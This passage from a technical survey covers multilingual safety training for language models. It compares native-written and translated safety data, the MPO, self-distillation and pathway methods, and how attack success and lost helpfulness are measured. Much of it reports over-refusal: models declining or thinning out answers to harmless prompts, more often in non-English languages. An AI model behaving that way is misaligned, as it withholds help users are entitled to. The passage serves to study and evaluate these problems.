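SFT on the preferred answers raised safety by 17.7 points. Having GPT-4 choose the better of two model-written answers accounted for 7.4 points of that gain. Adding DPO improved ordinary answers but not safety. The training also made the model worse at translating, which the researchers attribute to a lack of translation examples in the data.

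The researchers also tested the models on the prompts native speakers had written in each language. After SFT and DPO, harmful answers to these prompts fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi, relative to the original model, but by only 32% in French. Although harmful answers fell overall in French, they became more common for local French prompts, and the researchers don't explain why.

#### What the human seeds added

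The experiment can't show what the human seeds contributed, because no run used seeds written by a model. The closest evidence comes from models trained on global seeds, local seeds, or both. The researchers measured the share of harmful answers these models gave to the native speakers' global prompts and to their local ones.

| Safety prompts in training | SFT: local harms | SFT: global harms | SFT and DPO: local harms | SFT and DPO: global harms |
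|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 12.7% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 12.6% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

After SFT and DPO, the model trained only on local prompts was the safest on both kinds of harm. This is the best argument in the study for paying native speakers, since local prompts are the ones a developer working in English is least likely to think of. Surprisingly, adding global prompts to the local ones made the model less safe. The differences are much smaller after SFT alone, and the study doesn't report repeated training runs, so a developer should repeat the comparison before paying for local prompts alone.

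Native speakers made a clearer difference as judges. Aakanksha and colleagues had them rate a sample of answers that GPT-4 had also rated. The native speakers found 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%. After SFT, the figures were 25.6% and 11.2%. Harm fell in both sets of ratings, and by more percentage points in the native speakers'. The paper calls the agreement between the two high, at 67% for the original model and 82% after SFT. But two judges who labeled answers at random, calling them harmful as often as the native speakers and GPT-4 did, would agree about 47% and 69% of the time.

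The prompts have since become an easy test. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of them even before further training. Later projects, including CultureGuard, have used the collection mainly to test models and classifiers. The Indonesian and Japanese datasets are more useful to a developer now deciding how to divide the work between people and models.

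### Training on Indonesian and Japanese data

Azmi and colleagues machine-translated general safety prompts from English, and a native speaker corrected the translations and replaced foreign names and institutions. The researchers also wrote 321 prompts by hand for harms specific to Indonesia, such as ethnic stereotypes, religious insults and disputes over history. The open model QwQ-32B then wrote more of these local prompts in the same style, and people checked them all, which brought the total to 1,042. The researchers had considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 for this step, but both models' safety filters blocked sensitive material.

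They kept 500 of the 2,514 prompts for testing and used the other 2,014, with answers from GPT-4o, for training. Just over half of the training prompts started as translations. The table shows the results alongside those from the other two projects. Each project used its own test and judging rules, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Project | Source of the prompts | Source of the answers | Training examples | ASR before | ASR after |
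|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues, six languages | A model, from human seeds | Models | 5,457 | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Azmi and colleagues, Indonesian | Edited translations, people and a model | GPT-4o | 2,014 | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| Suzuki and colleagues, Japanese | People | People | 1,464 | 44.5% | 15.3% |

The Indonesian model, Sailor2 8B, also became safer in two languages that its safety training didn't include. Its attack success rate fell from 39.2% to 9.0% in Javanese and from 35.6% to 9.0% in Sundanese, while its scores on six Indonesian knowledge and reasoning tests changed by less than a point. A developer might therefore start with native writers in one widely used language, then test the model in neighbouring languages before hiring more writers.

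However, the test favoured the trained model. The researchers split the prompts into training and test sets after QwQ-32B had generated variants of the handwritten ones, so close variants of the same prompt could appear in both sets. GPT-4o wrote the training answers and also judged the results. The test included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it can't show whether the model learned to refuse too much.

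Suzuki and colleagues tested how much a small handwritten set of safety data could improve the safety of a 13-billion-parameter Japanese model. The model also trained on about 132,000 general examples, so the safety pairs would have been only about 1% of the data if each was used once. The researchers tried two sizes of safety set, and either used each pair once or copied it 16 times.

| Safety pairs | ASR, each pair used once | ASR, each pair copied 16 times |
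|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | – |
| 762 | 35.7% | 21.8% |
| 1,464 | 27.4% | 15.3% |

Copying existing examples lowered the rate by 12 to 14 points and required no new writing. Roughly doubling the number of pairs lowered it by another 6 to 8 points. A developer should therefore try giving existing examples more weight before paying for new ones. The model's score on a general test did not fall, but that test has no questions designed to provoke needless refusals.

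### Do models fail more often on local prompts?

Azmi and colleagues tested ten models on 123 local prompts and 377 general ones that began as translations. In formal Indonesian, all ten models gave unsafe answers more often to the local prompts. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 36% of the local prompts and about 15% of the general ones. For GPT-4o, the rates were closer, at 11% and 9%.

The subject matter of the prompts may explain much of this. All ten models did even worse on the translated prompts about misinformation than on the local set. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 30% of those misinformation prompts. Many of the local prompts concern the supernatural, and an answer counts as unsafe if it presents a supernatural claim without explaining that science hasn't confirmed it. These prompts may be hard for the same reason as the misinformation prompts, regardless of where they came from.

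Oppong and colleagues reviewed answers in African languages and found that localized prompts exposed further failures. In several of these, the model misunderstood a local phrase that it had understood in a literal translation. In Twi, prompts on culturally familiar subjects tended to receive milder or less consistent caution than prompts from a standard English dataset.

UbuntuGuard separates language from subject more clearly, although it tests models as safety classifiers and doesn't train any. Its dialogues are about African settings, and each comes with a written policy that the classifier must apply. In English, most of the general-purpose models reached F1 scores above 96. When both the dialogue and the policy were in African languages, DeepSeek 3.1's score fell from 98.4 to 80.6 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's fell from 98.0 to 71.8. The subjects were the same, so the drop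 must come from the change of language or from translation errors. The English results don't prove that the models understand local norms, because the policies may have supplied local knowledge the models lacked, and because models also wrote the dialogues.

### Who decides what is harmful

Supporters of native data can point to harms that no English dataset contains. Suzuki and colleagues did not ask their writers for Japanese subjects, yet 27% of the pairs included something specific to Japanese culture. Native writers also phrase requests as people in their country do. Aakanksha and colleagues' Hindi writers typed their prompts in Latin letters, as many Hindi speakers do online. The researchers then converted the prompts to Hindi script by machine, which removed a feature that a safety test should probably keep.

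People who live with a norm also have a more legitimate claim to define it than a developer abroad, and a model trained mostly on English labels may misjudge what is risky elsewhere. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared English with Arabic, Persian and Turkish prompts in 26 models. Switching to the local language made models refuse less often when the prompt gave them a local identity, and more often when it cast them as observers. The study suggests that English-heavy safety training leaves models badly calibrated in these languages, but not consistently too strict or too lenient, so more refusal data alone would not correct the problem.

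But a handful of writers can't decide what a whole country considers harmful. One French prompt in the Aya collection asks for ideas to expose the incompetence of the French police and get their funding cut. The writer labelled it a local harm, although many French people would consider it an ordinary political request. If a developer pairs the prompt with a refusal, the model learns one annotator's politics. IndoSafety likewise requires models to refuse to support regional separatism, a norm that some people in regions with independence movements would dispute.

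Cost strengthens this objection. About two thirds of the Aya prompts and nearly three quarters of the Japanese pairs aren't specific to one culture, and a developer could get many of those by translation. Native speakers' time is better spent on local harms, on borderline cases where the right answer depends on local law or custom, and on checking labels. For disputed cases, the developer should recruit people from different regions and political or religious groups, and keep all their labels, not just the majority's.

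### Writing seeds and checking samples

A project can combine human judgement with cheap generation by having people work at the beginning and the end. For one language, it might run as follows:

1. A varied group of native speakers writes about 300 prompts on local harms, with a harmless lookalike for each where one exists.
2. They write full answers to the borderline prompts and a few dozen refusals, which a model can use as examples of tone and local advice.
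3. A model produces variants of the prompts and drafts the remaining answers, while edited translations cover global harms.
4. Two native speakers independently label a random sample of the result, and a third settles disagreements.
5. The developer repairs or removes any category with too many faults, then draws a new sample.

If the reviewers find ten faulty prompts in a random sample of 200, the fault rate in the whole set is probably between 3% and 9%. At 45 seconds per prompt, each reviewer needs two and a half hours to label the sample. Checking answers takes longer, and so does labeling a separate sample for each category.

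The reviewers must read the final text in the target language. UbuntuGuard started with queries by African experts but used only the English ones, then translated the resulting policies and dialogues into the African languages with Google Translate. An automatic quality check, with a threshold set from the four volunteers' judgements, rejected three quarters of the Igbo test items. It also led Abdullahi and colleagues to drop an eleventh language, Tumbuka. To save computing, they ran the check only on the test items, so the 1,854 Igbo training items may contain a similar share of bad translations. Every Ewe test item passed, but no Ewe speaker had checked any of them.

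## Training methods that need less data per language

Translating, generating and writing examples all add data for every new language. A developer can also change the training method so that the model learns partly from its own behaviour in English. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as in English. Qin and colleagues trained a model to answer a Bengali prompt as it would if it were also given the English version. *Who Bridges Safety?* describes a method that changes only the small part of a model that transfers refusals across languages.

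All three methods still use some data in languages other than English:

| Method | Prompts in each training language | Answers in each training language | Training languages besides English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, by Zhao and colleagues | 100, machine-translated | A safe and an unsafe answer to each prompt, machine-translated | Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili |
| Self-distillation, by Qin and colleagues | Up to 2,800, translated and proofread | None | Chinese, Arabic, Bengali |
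| Pathway training, in *Who Bridges Safety?* | Translated harmful prompts | A safe answer to each prompt, translated | Nine, including Korean, Swahili and Nepali |

### Matching the English reward gap

A model that refuses reliably in English gives a refusal a much higher probability than a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues measure this preference with a "reward gap". For a prompt *x* with a safe answer *y*₊ and an unsafe answer *y*₋, it is

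$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log \pi(y_+\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log \pi(y_-\mid x)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. Dividing by length matters because refusals are short, and a long answer has a low total probability whatever it contains.

The researchers measured the gap on 100 English pairs and their translations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, which means that the typical token of the refusal was nearly five times as probable as the typical token of the harmful answer. In Swahili, the gap was 0.05, so the two were almost equally probable. The attack success rate on the same prompts was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili. The gap is only a rough guide to safety, since Chinese and Korean had similar gaps (0.36 and 0.29) but very different attack success rates (22% and 50%).

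MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, trains the gap in each target language towards the English gap for the same pair:

$$L_{\mathrm{MPO}} = \left(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}_{\text{target}} - \mathrm{RG}_{\text{English}}\right)^2 + \lVert h - h_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$$

A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English gap, so the target stays fixed during training. The constant β scales the target-language gap, and values of 1 or 1.5 worked best. The vector *h* is the model's internal state at the end of an English prompt, and *h*_ref is the frozen copy's state at the same point. Penalizing the distance between them keeps the model's English behaviour close to the original.

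Suppose one pair has the average gaps just given, and β is 1. The model gives the Swahili refusal an average log-probability of −1.20 per token and the harmful answer −1.25, so the gap is 0.05 and the squared difference is (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34. If training moves the two averages to −0.90 and −1.90, the gap becomes 1.00 and the squared difference falls to 0.34. The squared difference reaches zero at a gap of 1.58 and rises again beyond that. But the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the harmful one, so DPO keeps training the model to favor the preferred answer even when the pair is badly translated. This may help explain why MPO works better than DPO with poor translations.

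To make the training data, Zhao and colleagues took 100 harmful English prompts, each with an unsafe answer, from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The model being trained wrote a refusal to each prompt, and Google Translate translated the prompts, unsafe answers and refusals into six languages. Each language therefore needed 300 translated texts but no human writing or correction. The table shows the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail after training on the same 700 pairs with different methods. ORPO is another preference method that doesn't use a reference model.

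| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| SFT | 12.7% | 9.8% | 31.4% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| ORPO | 9.5% | 2.9% | 15.2% | 1.3% | 18.7% | 21.3% | 11.5% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

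MPO lowered the average by 26 points, and DPO lowered it by 17 with the same data. Most of the safety gain therefore came from training on 100 pairs per language rather than from the choice of method. MPO's advantage was largest in Swahili, where DPO hardly helped. The differences were smaller for Google's Gemma 2 9B, which started at 11.0% and ended at 10.6% with DPO, 8.8% with ORPO and 6.8% with MPO. General ability changed little. In the six target languages, Llama's score on exam questions fell from 45.4 to 44.7, while its score on school mathematics rose from 40.1 to 44.7.

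MPO depends on a language in which the model is already safe. When the researchers replaced the English gap with the Arabic one, the average ASR was 17.0%. It was 44.5% with the Swahili gap and 58.2% with the Bengali gap, both worse than before training. For Qwen2.5 7B, which handles both English and Chinese well, Chinese was a better source than English.

The method is also sensitive to design details. The average rose to 45.1% without the division by length, and to 42.1% when the researchers replaced the penalty on internal states with a more common penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities.

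### Worse translations and different amounts of data

Zhao and colleagues tested how much MPO depends on good translations by translating the training data with three versions of NLLB, Meta's open translation model, with 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. The larger versions generally translate more accurately. MPO gave the lowest ASR on MultiJail with all three. The other methods' results varied considerably with the translation model and remained unreliable even with the largest.

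A developer with only a mediocre translation system for a language might therefore still get useful results from MPO. But model size is an indirect measure of translation quality, and even the largest NLLB model may translate some languages badly. The experiment doesn't establish how many prompts can lose their meaning in translation before MPO fails too.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of pairs per language. Every method gained less from each addition as the dataset grew. MPO stayed stable and had the lowest attack success rate throughout, while the other methods eventually got worse. The researchers conclude that improving the training signal helps far more than adding data.

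Suzuki and colleagues, by contrast, gained another 6 to 8 points when they roughly doubled the number of handwritten Japanese pairs. Their model may have had more to learn from each example, whereas Llama 3.1 already refused most harmful English prompts and only had to extend that behaviour to other languages.

### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In Qin and colleagues' multilingual self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, but the teacher gets more information. For a harmful prompt in Bengali, training works as follows:

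1. The teacher receives the Bengali prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
2. The student receives only the Bengali prompt.
3. One of them writes an answer. The student writes it in the "on-policy" version of the method, and the teacher in the "off-policy" version.
4. At each token of this answer, the procedure compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
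5. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays frozen.

The loss adds up these differences over the *n* tokens of the answer:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\, D\left(p_{\text{student},t}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher},t}\right)$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The weight *w* is the teacher's certainty multiplied by one minus the student's probability for the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The procedure then rescales the weights to average 1 over the answer. Training therefore concentrates on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student is likely to differ, such as those at the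 start of a refusal.

The developer needs each prompt in English and the target language, but no answers in any language. Qin and colleagues used XSafety's professionally proofread prompts, so their results don't show how well the method works with raw machine translation. They acknowledge that poor translations can weaken the method.

The tests covered four models and ten languages, six of which were held out: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. The table shows the average ASR on MultiJail. For SFT, DPO and MPO, GPT-4o wrote answers to the same XSafety prompts.

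| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | MPO | Self-distillation, off-policy | Self-distillation, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Both versions of self-distillation had a lower average than the other methods in every model. The improvement extended to the six held-out languages. In Llama 3, on-policy training reduced their average from 28.9% to 2.5%, compared with 11.9% for DPO. The largest drop was in Swahili, from 69.5% to 4.1%.

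Qwen3's results were much worse in Swahili, where off-policy training lowered the ASR only from 94.9% to 63.8%. However, the ASR counts invalid answers (garbled or irrelevant text) as successful attacks, and these accounted for 57.1 of the remaining 63.8 points. Only 6.7 points came from unsafe answers. Much of the 95% rate that remained after SFT and DPO may therefore also reflect an inability to write Swahili. Self-distillation can't supply that ability, because the teacher is the same model and also has to answer in Swahili.

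Qin and colleagues checked whether the gains depended on their judge, GPT-4o. On a second test, based on PKU-SafeRLHF, on-policy training cut Llama 3's ASR from 15.8% to 1.8% according to GPT-4o, from 12.2% to 1.7% according to GPT-5.5, and from 15.3% to 2.2% according to GLM-5.2.

The comparison with SFT is less convincing because the SFT run evidently damaged the model. It cut Llama 3's score on a multilingual exam from 48.2 to 17.7, below the 25 that random guessing would give on four-choice questions, while on-policy self-distillation left the score unchanged. A gentler SFT run might have compared better.

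Both the English prompt and the reasoning instruction were important. When the teacher had only the English prompt, Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 7.0% and an exam score of 30.3. Giving the teacher a finished refusal to copy produced even worse results, with an attack success rate of 11.6% and an exam score of 18.6. Qin and colleagues suspect that the model then learns a shortcut instead of the reasoning that leads to a refusal.

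### Training only the safety pathways

The method in *Who Bridges Safety?* limits which parts of the model training can change. A developer first has to find the parts involved in refusals:

1. The developer runs the model on harmful prompts with refusals and on ordinary prompts with helpful answers. The study used 802 of the former and 1,000 of the latter in each language.
2. In each layer, the procedure selects the neurons (single processing units) that contribute most to refusals and removes those that matter equally for ordinary answers.
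3. It links selected neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to become active together on harmful prompts, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. The linked neurons form a safety pathway.
4. SFT on prompts and refusals in English and the other languages then updates only the parameters attached to the English pathway, between 0.46% and 0.71% of the model.

The researchers mapped pathways in all ten languages, but the training step uses only the English map. A developer could therefore map the pathways with English data alone, but would still have to translate the training prompts and refusals. The method mainly reduces the number of parameters that change, which should help protect the model's other abilities.

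The study's most useful result for planning data production is its comparison of English-only training with training on English and other languages. The table shows the average ASR on MultiJail and AdvBench-X, a translated version of AdvBench.

| Model | Test | Untrained | English data only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench-X | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| | MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
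| Qwen3 8B | AdvBench-X | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| | MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

For Gemma, English data produced 8.5 of the 10.0 points gained on MultiJail. With English data alone, Qwen3 had an attack success rate of 23.39% on the same test, and adding the other languages lowered it to 8.29%. If the researchers added translations to the English examples, the multilingual training set was also larger than the English one, as in RefusEU.

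The Qwen3 result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The study reports the untrained model's attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail as 15.17% in one comparison and 28.11% in another, so training on English data made the model less safe by the first figure and slightly safer by the second. The two comparisons are supposed to cover different sets of languages, yet the trained model's ASR is 8.29% in both. Similar versions of the method also did far worse. Training on 4,773 pathway connections left an ASR of 23.49%, while the full method, with 5,038, reached 8.29%.

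In the other two models, the choice of parameters mattered much less. LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights, matched the pathway method on Gemma at 2.54% and came close on Llama 3.1 8B, at 5.94% compared with the pathway method's 4.97%. The study also reports lower rates than MPO, but its figures for MPO and the other preference methods are identical to Zhao and colleagues' for the same languages, so they probably come from that earlier experiment, which used different training data.

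To test transfer to new languages, the researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data. Across the five languages they left out, the average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali and from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. The figures for these low-resource languages are less certain than those for English because GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of the classifier Llama Guard 3 on 97% of English answers but only 65% to 67% of answers in Swahili, Nepali and Bengali.

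### How little data is enough

Together, the experiments suggest that 100 machine-translated preference pairs per language can remove most unsafe answers from a model of about 8 billion parameters that already refuses well in English. A developer could start with DPO on a set of that size, since it is already an established method, and try MPO if some languages remain unsafe.

MPO does not consistently outperform DPO. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, MPO had a higher average attack success rate on MultiJail than DPO in three of the four models. Qin and colleagues held out six of the ten test languages from training, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained on every language they tested in MultiJail. However, MPO preserved Llama 3's general knowledge better, with an exam score of 47.9 compared with 41.5 after DPO.

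The held-out results for Llama 3 and Gemma suggest that some languages need no safety data of their own, but nobody has established this for languages a model can barely read or write. None of these studies tested safety in Yoruba, Tajik or Bashkir, where refusal mechanisms appear weakest. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Results could differ in larger models, since in RefusEU the benefit of multilingual data appeared mainly in the 70B model.

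The tests are mostly translated English prompts, so they measure whether English refusals carry over, not whether the model respects local norms. Zhao and colleagues defend using English as a guide by treating safety rules as universal. That assumption is reasonable for a request for bomb-making instructions but not for the Dutch question about pepper spray. If the English behaviour is wrong for a country, all three methods will transfer that mistake to other languages more efficiently.

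Methods that use less data require more engineering. The developer needs full access to the model's parameters and, for MPO and pathway training, to its internal states. Zhao and colleagues considered five learning rates, three training lengths and three values of β for MPO, or 45 possible combinations. On-policy self-distillation requires generating a new answer for each prompt during training and running a second copy of the model over it.

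Whether self-distillation saves money depends on who would otherwise have produced the answers. Qin and colleagues estimate that generating the answers for their experiment with GPT-4o cost $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference methods, while self-distillation cost nothing. An engineer's time could easily cost more than that, so not having to buy answers from another model saves little in a project with three or four languages. The saving would be much larger if native speakers had to write or correct the answers, or if the project covered dozens of languages.

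## Lost helpfulness and the work of checking each language

Whatever the source of the safety data, and even if a developer uses less of it per language, safety training can make answers to harmless questions less helpful. The developer still has to test every language to find where this has happened and where the model still gives harmful answers.

### Measuring lost helpfulness

Over-refusal covers only the harmless prompts that a model declines to answer. A model can also answer and leave out useful details. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to capture both losses by comparing two versions of the same model, one with its safety training and one without. Both versions answer the same harmless prompt, and a model judge picks the more helpful answer. The Safety Cost in a language *L* is the rate at which the judge prefers the version without safety training:

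$$\mathrm{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{without}} \succ M_{\text{with}} \mid L)$$

The researchers then subtract the loss of helpfulness in English. If the loss is 42% in Thai and 30% in English, Thai speakers lose 12 percentage points more. Both versions are equally good at Thai, so poor Thai alone should not raise the figure.

The developers of the four models in the study have not released versions without safety training. Yoon and colleagues therefore used copies from which other people had removed the refusal direction. They drew 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the OR-Bench subset closest to harmful requests. GPT-4o translated the prompts into five languages, making 1,800 test items with the English originals. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers once in each order. The table averages the published losses in helpfulness over the three prompt sets, with Qwen3's reasoning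 mode switched off.

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai | Mean difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 33.6% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 38.6% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 41.4% | 40.6% | 40.9% | +10.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 44.1% | 51.9% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 48.9% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 55.6% | 47.0% | 44.1% | 43.8% | 45.0% | −10.3 points |

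Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages consistently lose more helpfulness than English speakers. Results from two of the four models support this, but Llama shows almost no average difference, and Qwen3 shows the opposite.

The absolute figures for lost helpfulness also need careful interpretation. A figure of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful, and 18 of the 24 figures are lower, so the judge usually preferred the version with safety training. Removing the refusal direction may have damaged the models in other ways, so the differences between languages are more informative than the absolute figures.

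Refusals explain only part of the differences. On OR-Bench-Hard, Gemma refused 53% of the Vietnamese prompts and 22% of the English ones, and its Safety Cost was 54% in Vietnamese and 24% in English. But on the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, it refused only 6% in Korean and 1% in English, while its Safety Cost was 33% and 7.5%. In such cases both versions usually answered, and the judge most often preferred an answer because it gave more usable steps or covered more of the question. For a prompt about testing security cameras, for example, the preferred answer added checks of camera movement and connected alarms. A developer who counts only refusals, such as the fifth of harmless prompts that Olmo refused after training on MSafeTemp, will miss this loss of helpfulness.

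#### How far to trust the comparison

Judges often favour longer answers, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis on pairs of similar length. Gemma's mean difference fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. On 300 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, Qwen2.5's difference disappeared but Gemma's was still 6.2 points, so perhaps a third of Gemma's original difference has little to do with sensitive subjects.

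A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, found similar differences on a subset of the prompts. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs, and agreed with the judge in 88% to 93% of cases where both chose a winner. Native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese translations highly, but none rated the Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai translations.

Another problem is that the measure counts any caution as a loss, even on prompts where some developers would want a model to hold back, because the judge had instructions to ignore safety policy and prefer the answer that gives more of what the user asked for. For example, one OR-Bench-Hard prompt asks for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. Llama refused, and the judge preferred the version that answered. Translation can also change how dangerous a prompt sounds, especially in XSTest, which has many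 double meanings.

#### Matched checkpoints

Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3 8B from the base model to avoid relying on altered models. They trained both on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions, balanced across six languages. They then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary instructions in those languages and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. They compared the two on XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard and a third set of harmless prompts, FalseReject.

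The Safety Cost was highest in English, at 57.9%, as it was with the released Qwen3 32B. It was 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.5% in Chinese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai. Yoon and colleagues left out Korean because both versions often wrote broken Korean. They treat the agreement with Qwen3 32B as support for their method, but it can't support their main claim about other languages.

The experiment suggests that if a developer trains on English data alone, any loss of helpfulness may fall mainly on English speakers. That would be good for speakers of other languages only if the refusals transferred to their languages, and the paper gives no rates of unsafe answers for these two versions.

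### When weak safety and lost helpfulness coincide

Yoon and colleagues found that a model can be both less safe and less helpful in one language than in another, which they call a double penalty. On MultiJail, Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 15.2% of the harmful prompts in Arabic and 7.9% in English, and its Safety Cost was also higher in Arabic. Gemma gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of the Vietnamese prompts and 5.4% of the English ones, and its Safety Cost was more than twice as high in Vietnamese as in English.

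Wang and colleagues found that models separate harmful and harmless prompts less clearly in languages other than English. This can cause a model both to answer some harmful prompts and to refuse some harmless ones. Adding only refusals to the training data may then make the model answer fewer harmful prompts but refuse more harmless ones.

Yoon and colleagues write that most of the languages suffer this double penalty, a smaller safety gain and a higher Safety Cost than English, but their published figures show both in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language. They attribute Qwen3's low Safety Cost outside English to its refusals failing to trigger there. But Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the English prompts, 6.7% of the Thai, 3.5% of the Chinese and 10.2% of the Korean, so that explanation fits Korean better than the other languages.

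### What a test in one language needs

A test for each language needs harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that resemble them, written in that language. It should record whether the model refused, how helpful its answers were, and whether it replied in the right language, since English-only training often made the smaller RefusEU model switch languages. A developer who trains the model can compare it with the checkpoint saved just before safety training, so they don't need a copy with the refusal direction removed.

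A native speaker should read the prompts before anyone relies on the results. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts in MultiJail against the English originals. Although native speakers had also made those translations, the raters found 40 of them poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably faulty. In one, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it. The English originals have problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, and native speakers pointed out one that asks how to stop criminals from using a credit card.

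The judge must also label answers accurately in each language. Zhang and colleagues had two people check GPT-5.2's labels on 30 answers per language and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese, and 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. It was 1.0 in Swahili, but the Swahili checkers read the answers through Google Translate, so they could have missed the same things as the judge. Thirty answers per language are also too few to establish small differences between languages.

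The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate as much as the training does. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o mini's attack success rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% on the same answers. A developer should therefore use the same judge before and after training.

When no judge works well in a language, answers can be translated into English before they are judged. The best evidence for this concerns classifiers that detect toxic posts rather than models that refuse requests. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) found that classifying English translations of posts worked better in 13 of 16 languages than applying a classifier directly to a language or kind of text it hadn't been trained on. The benefit was greater for languages with more data and better translation systems, so the method helps least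 where judges are likely to be weakest. In low-resource languages, ordinary classifiers usually judged the translated text better than language models did.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful Swahili prompts unsafely. Its measured attack success rate is 10%, but a different 100 prompts would probably give a different result. With a measured rate *p* and *n* independent prompts, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

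$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin here is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.059, or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 4% and 16%. With 200 prompts the margin is still about 4 points. A safety gain is harder to measure because the rates before and after training are both uncertain. The last column below is based on an assumed fall in the measured rate from 15% to 10%, a gain of 5 points.

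| Harmful prompts | Likely range for a measured rate of 10% | Likely range for a measured gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% to 16% | −4 to 14 points |
| 200 | 6% to 14% | −1 to 11 points |
| 400 | 7% to 13% | 0 to 10 points |
| 1,000 | 8% to 12% | 2 to 8 points |

With 100 or 200 prompts, the developer can't tell whether this training helped. The calculation treats the two tests as separate samples, but using the same prompts both times usually narrows the range, because difficult prompts affect both results. Even a model that gives no unsafe answers to 100 prompts could have a true unsafe-answer rate of nearly 4%.

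Testing many languages also makes it more likely that at least one result will be misleading. If a developer tests 20 languages and calculates a 95% range for each, on average one of those ranges will miss the true rate. The worst result may be partly due to chance, so it's sensible to test that language again on new prompts before paying for more data.

By the same arithmetic, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points between two languages in Yoon and colleagues' table, where each Safety Cost comes from 300 prompts. All of Gemma's differences from English exceed that margin, as do Qwen2.5's except in Chinese, but none of Llama's do. Llama's increases in unsafe answers in Arabic and Vietnamese exceed the margin for MultiJail's 315 prompts, while Gemma's don't. By this rough measure, no combination of model and language clearly shows both parts of the double penalty.

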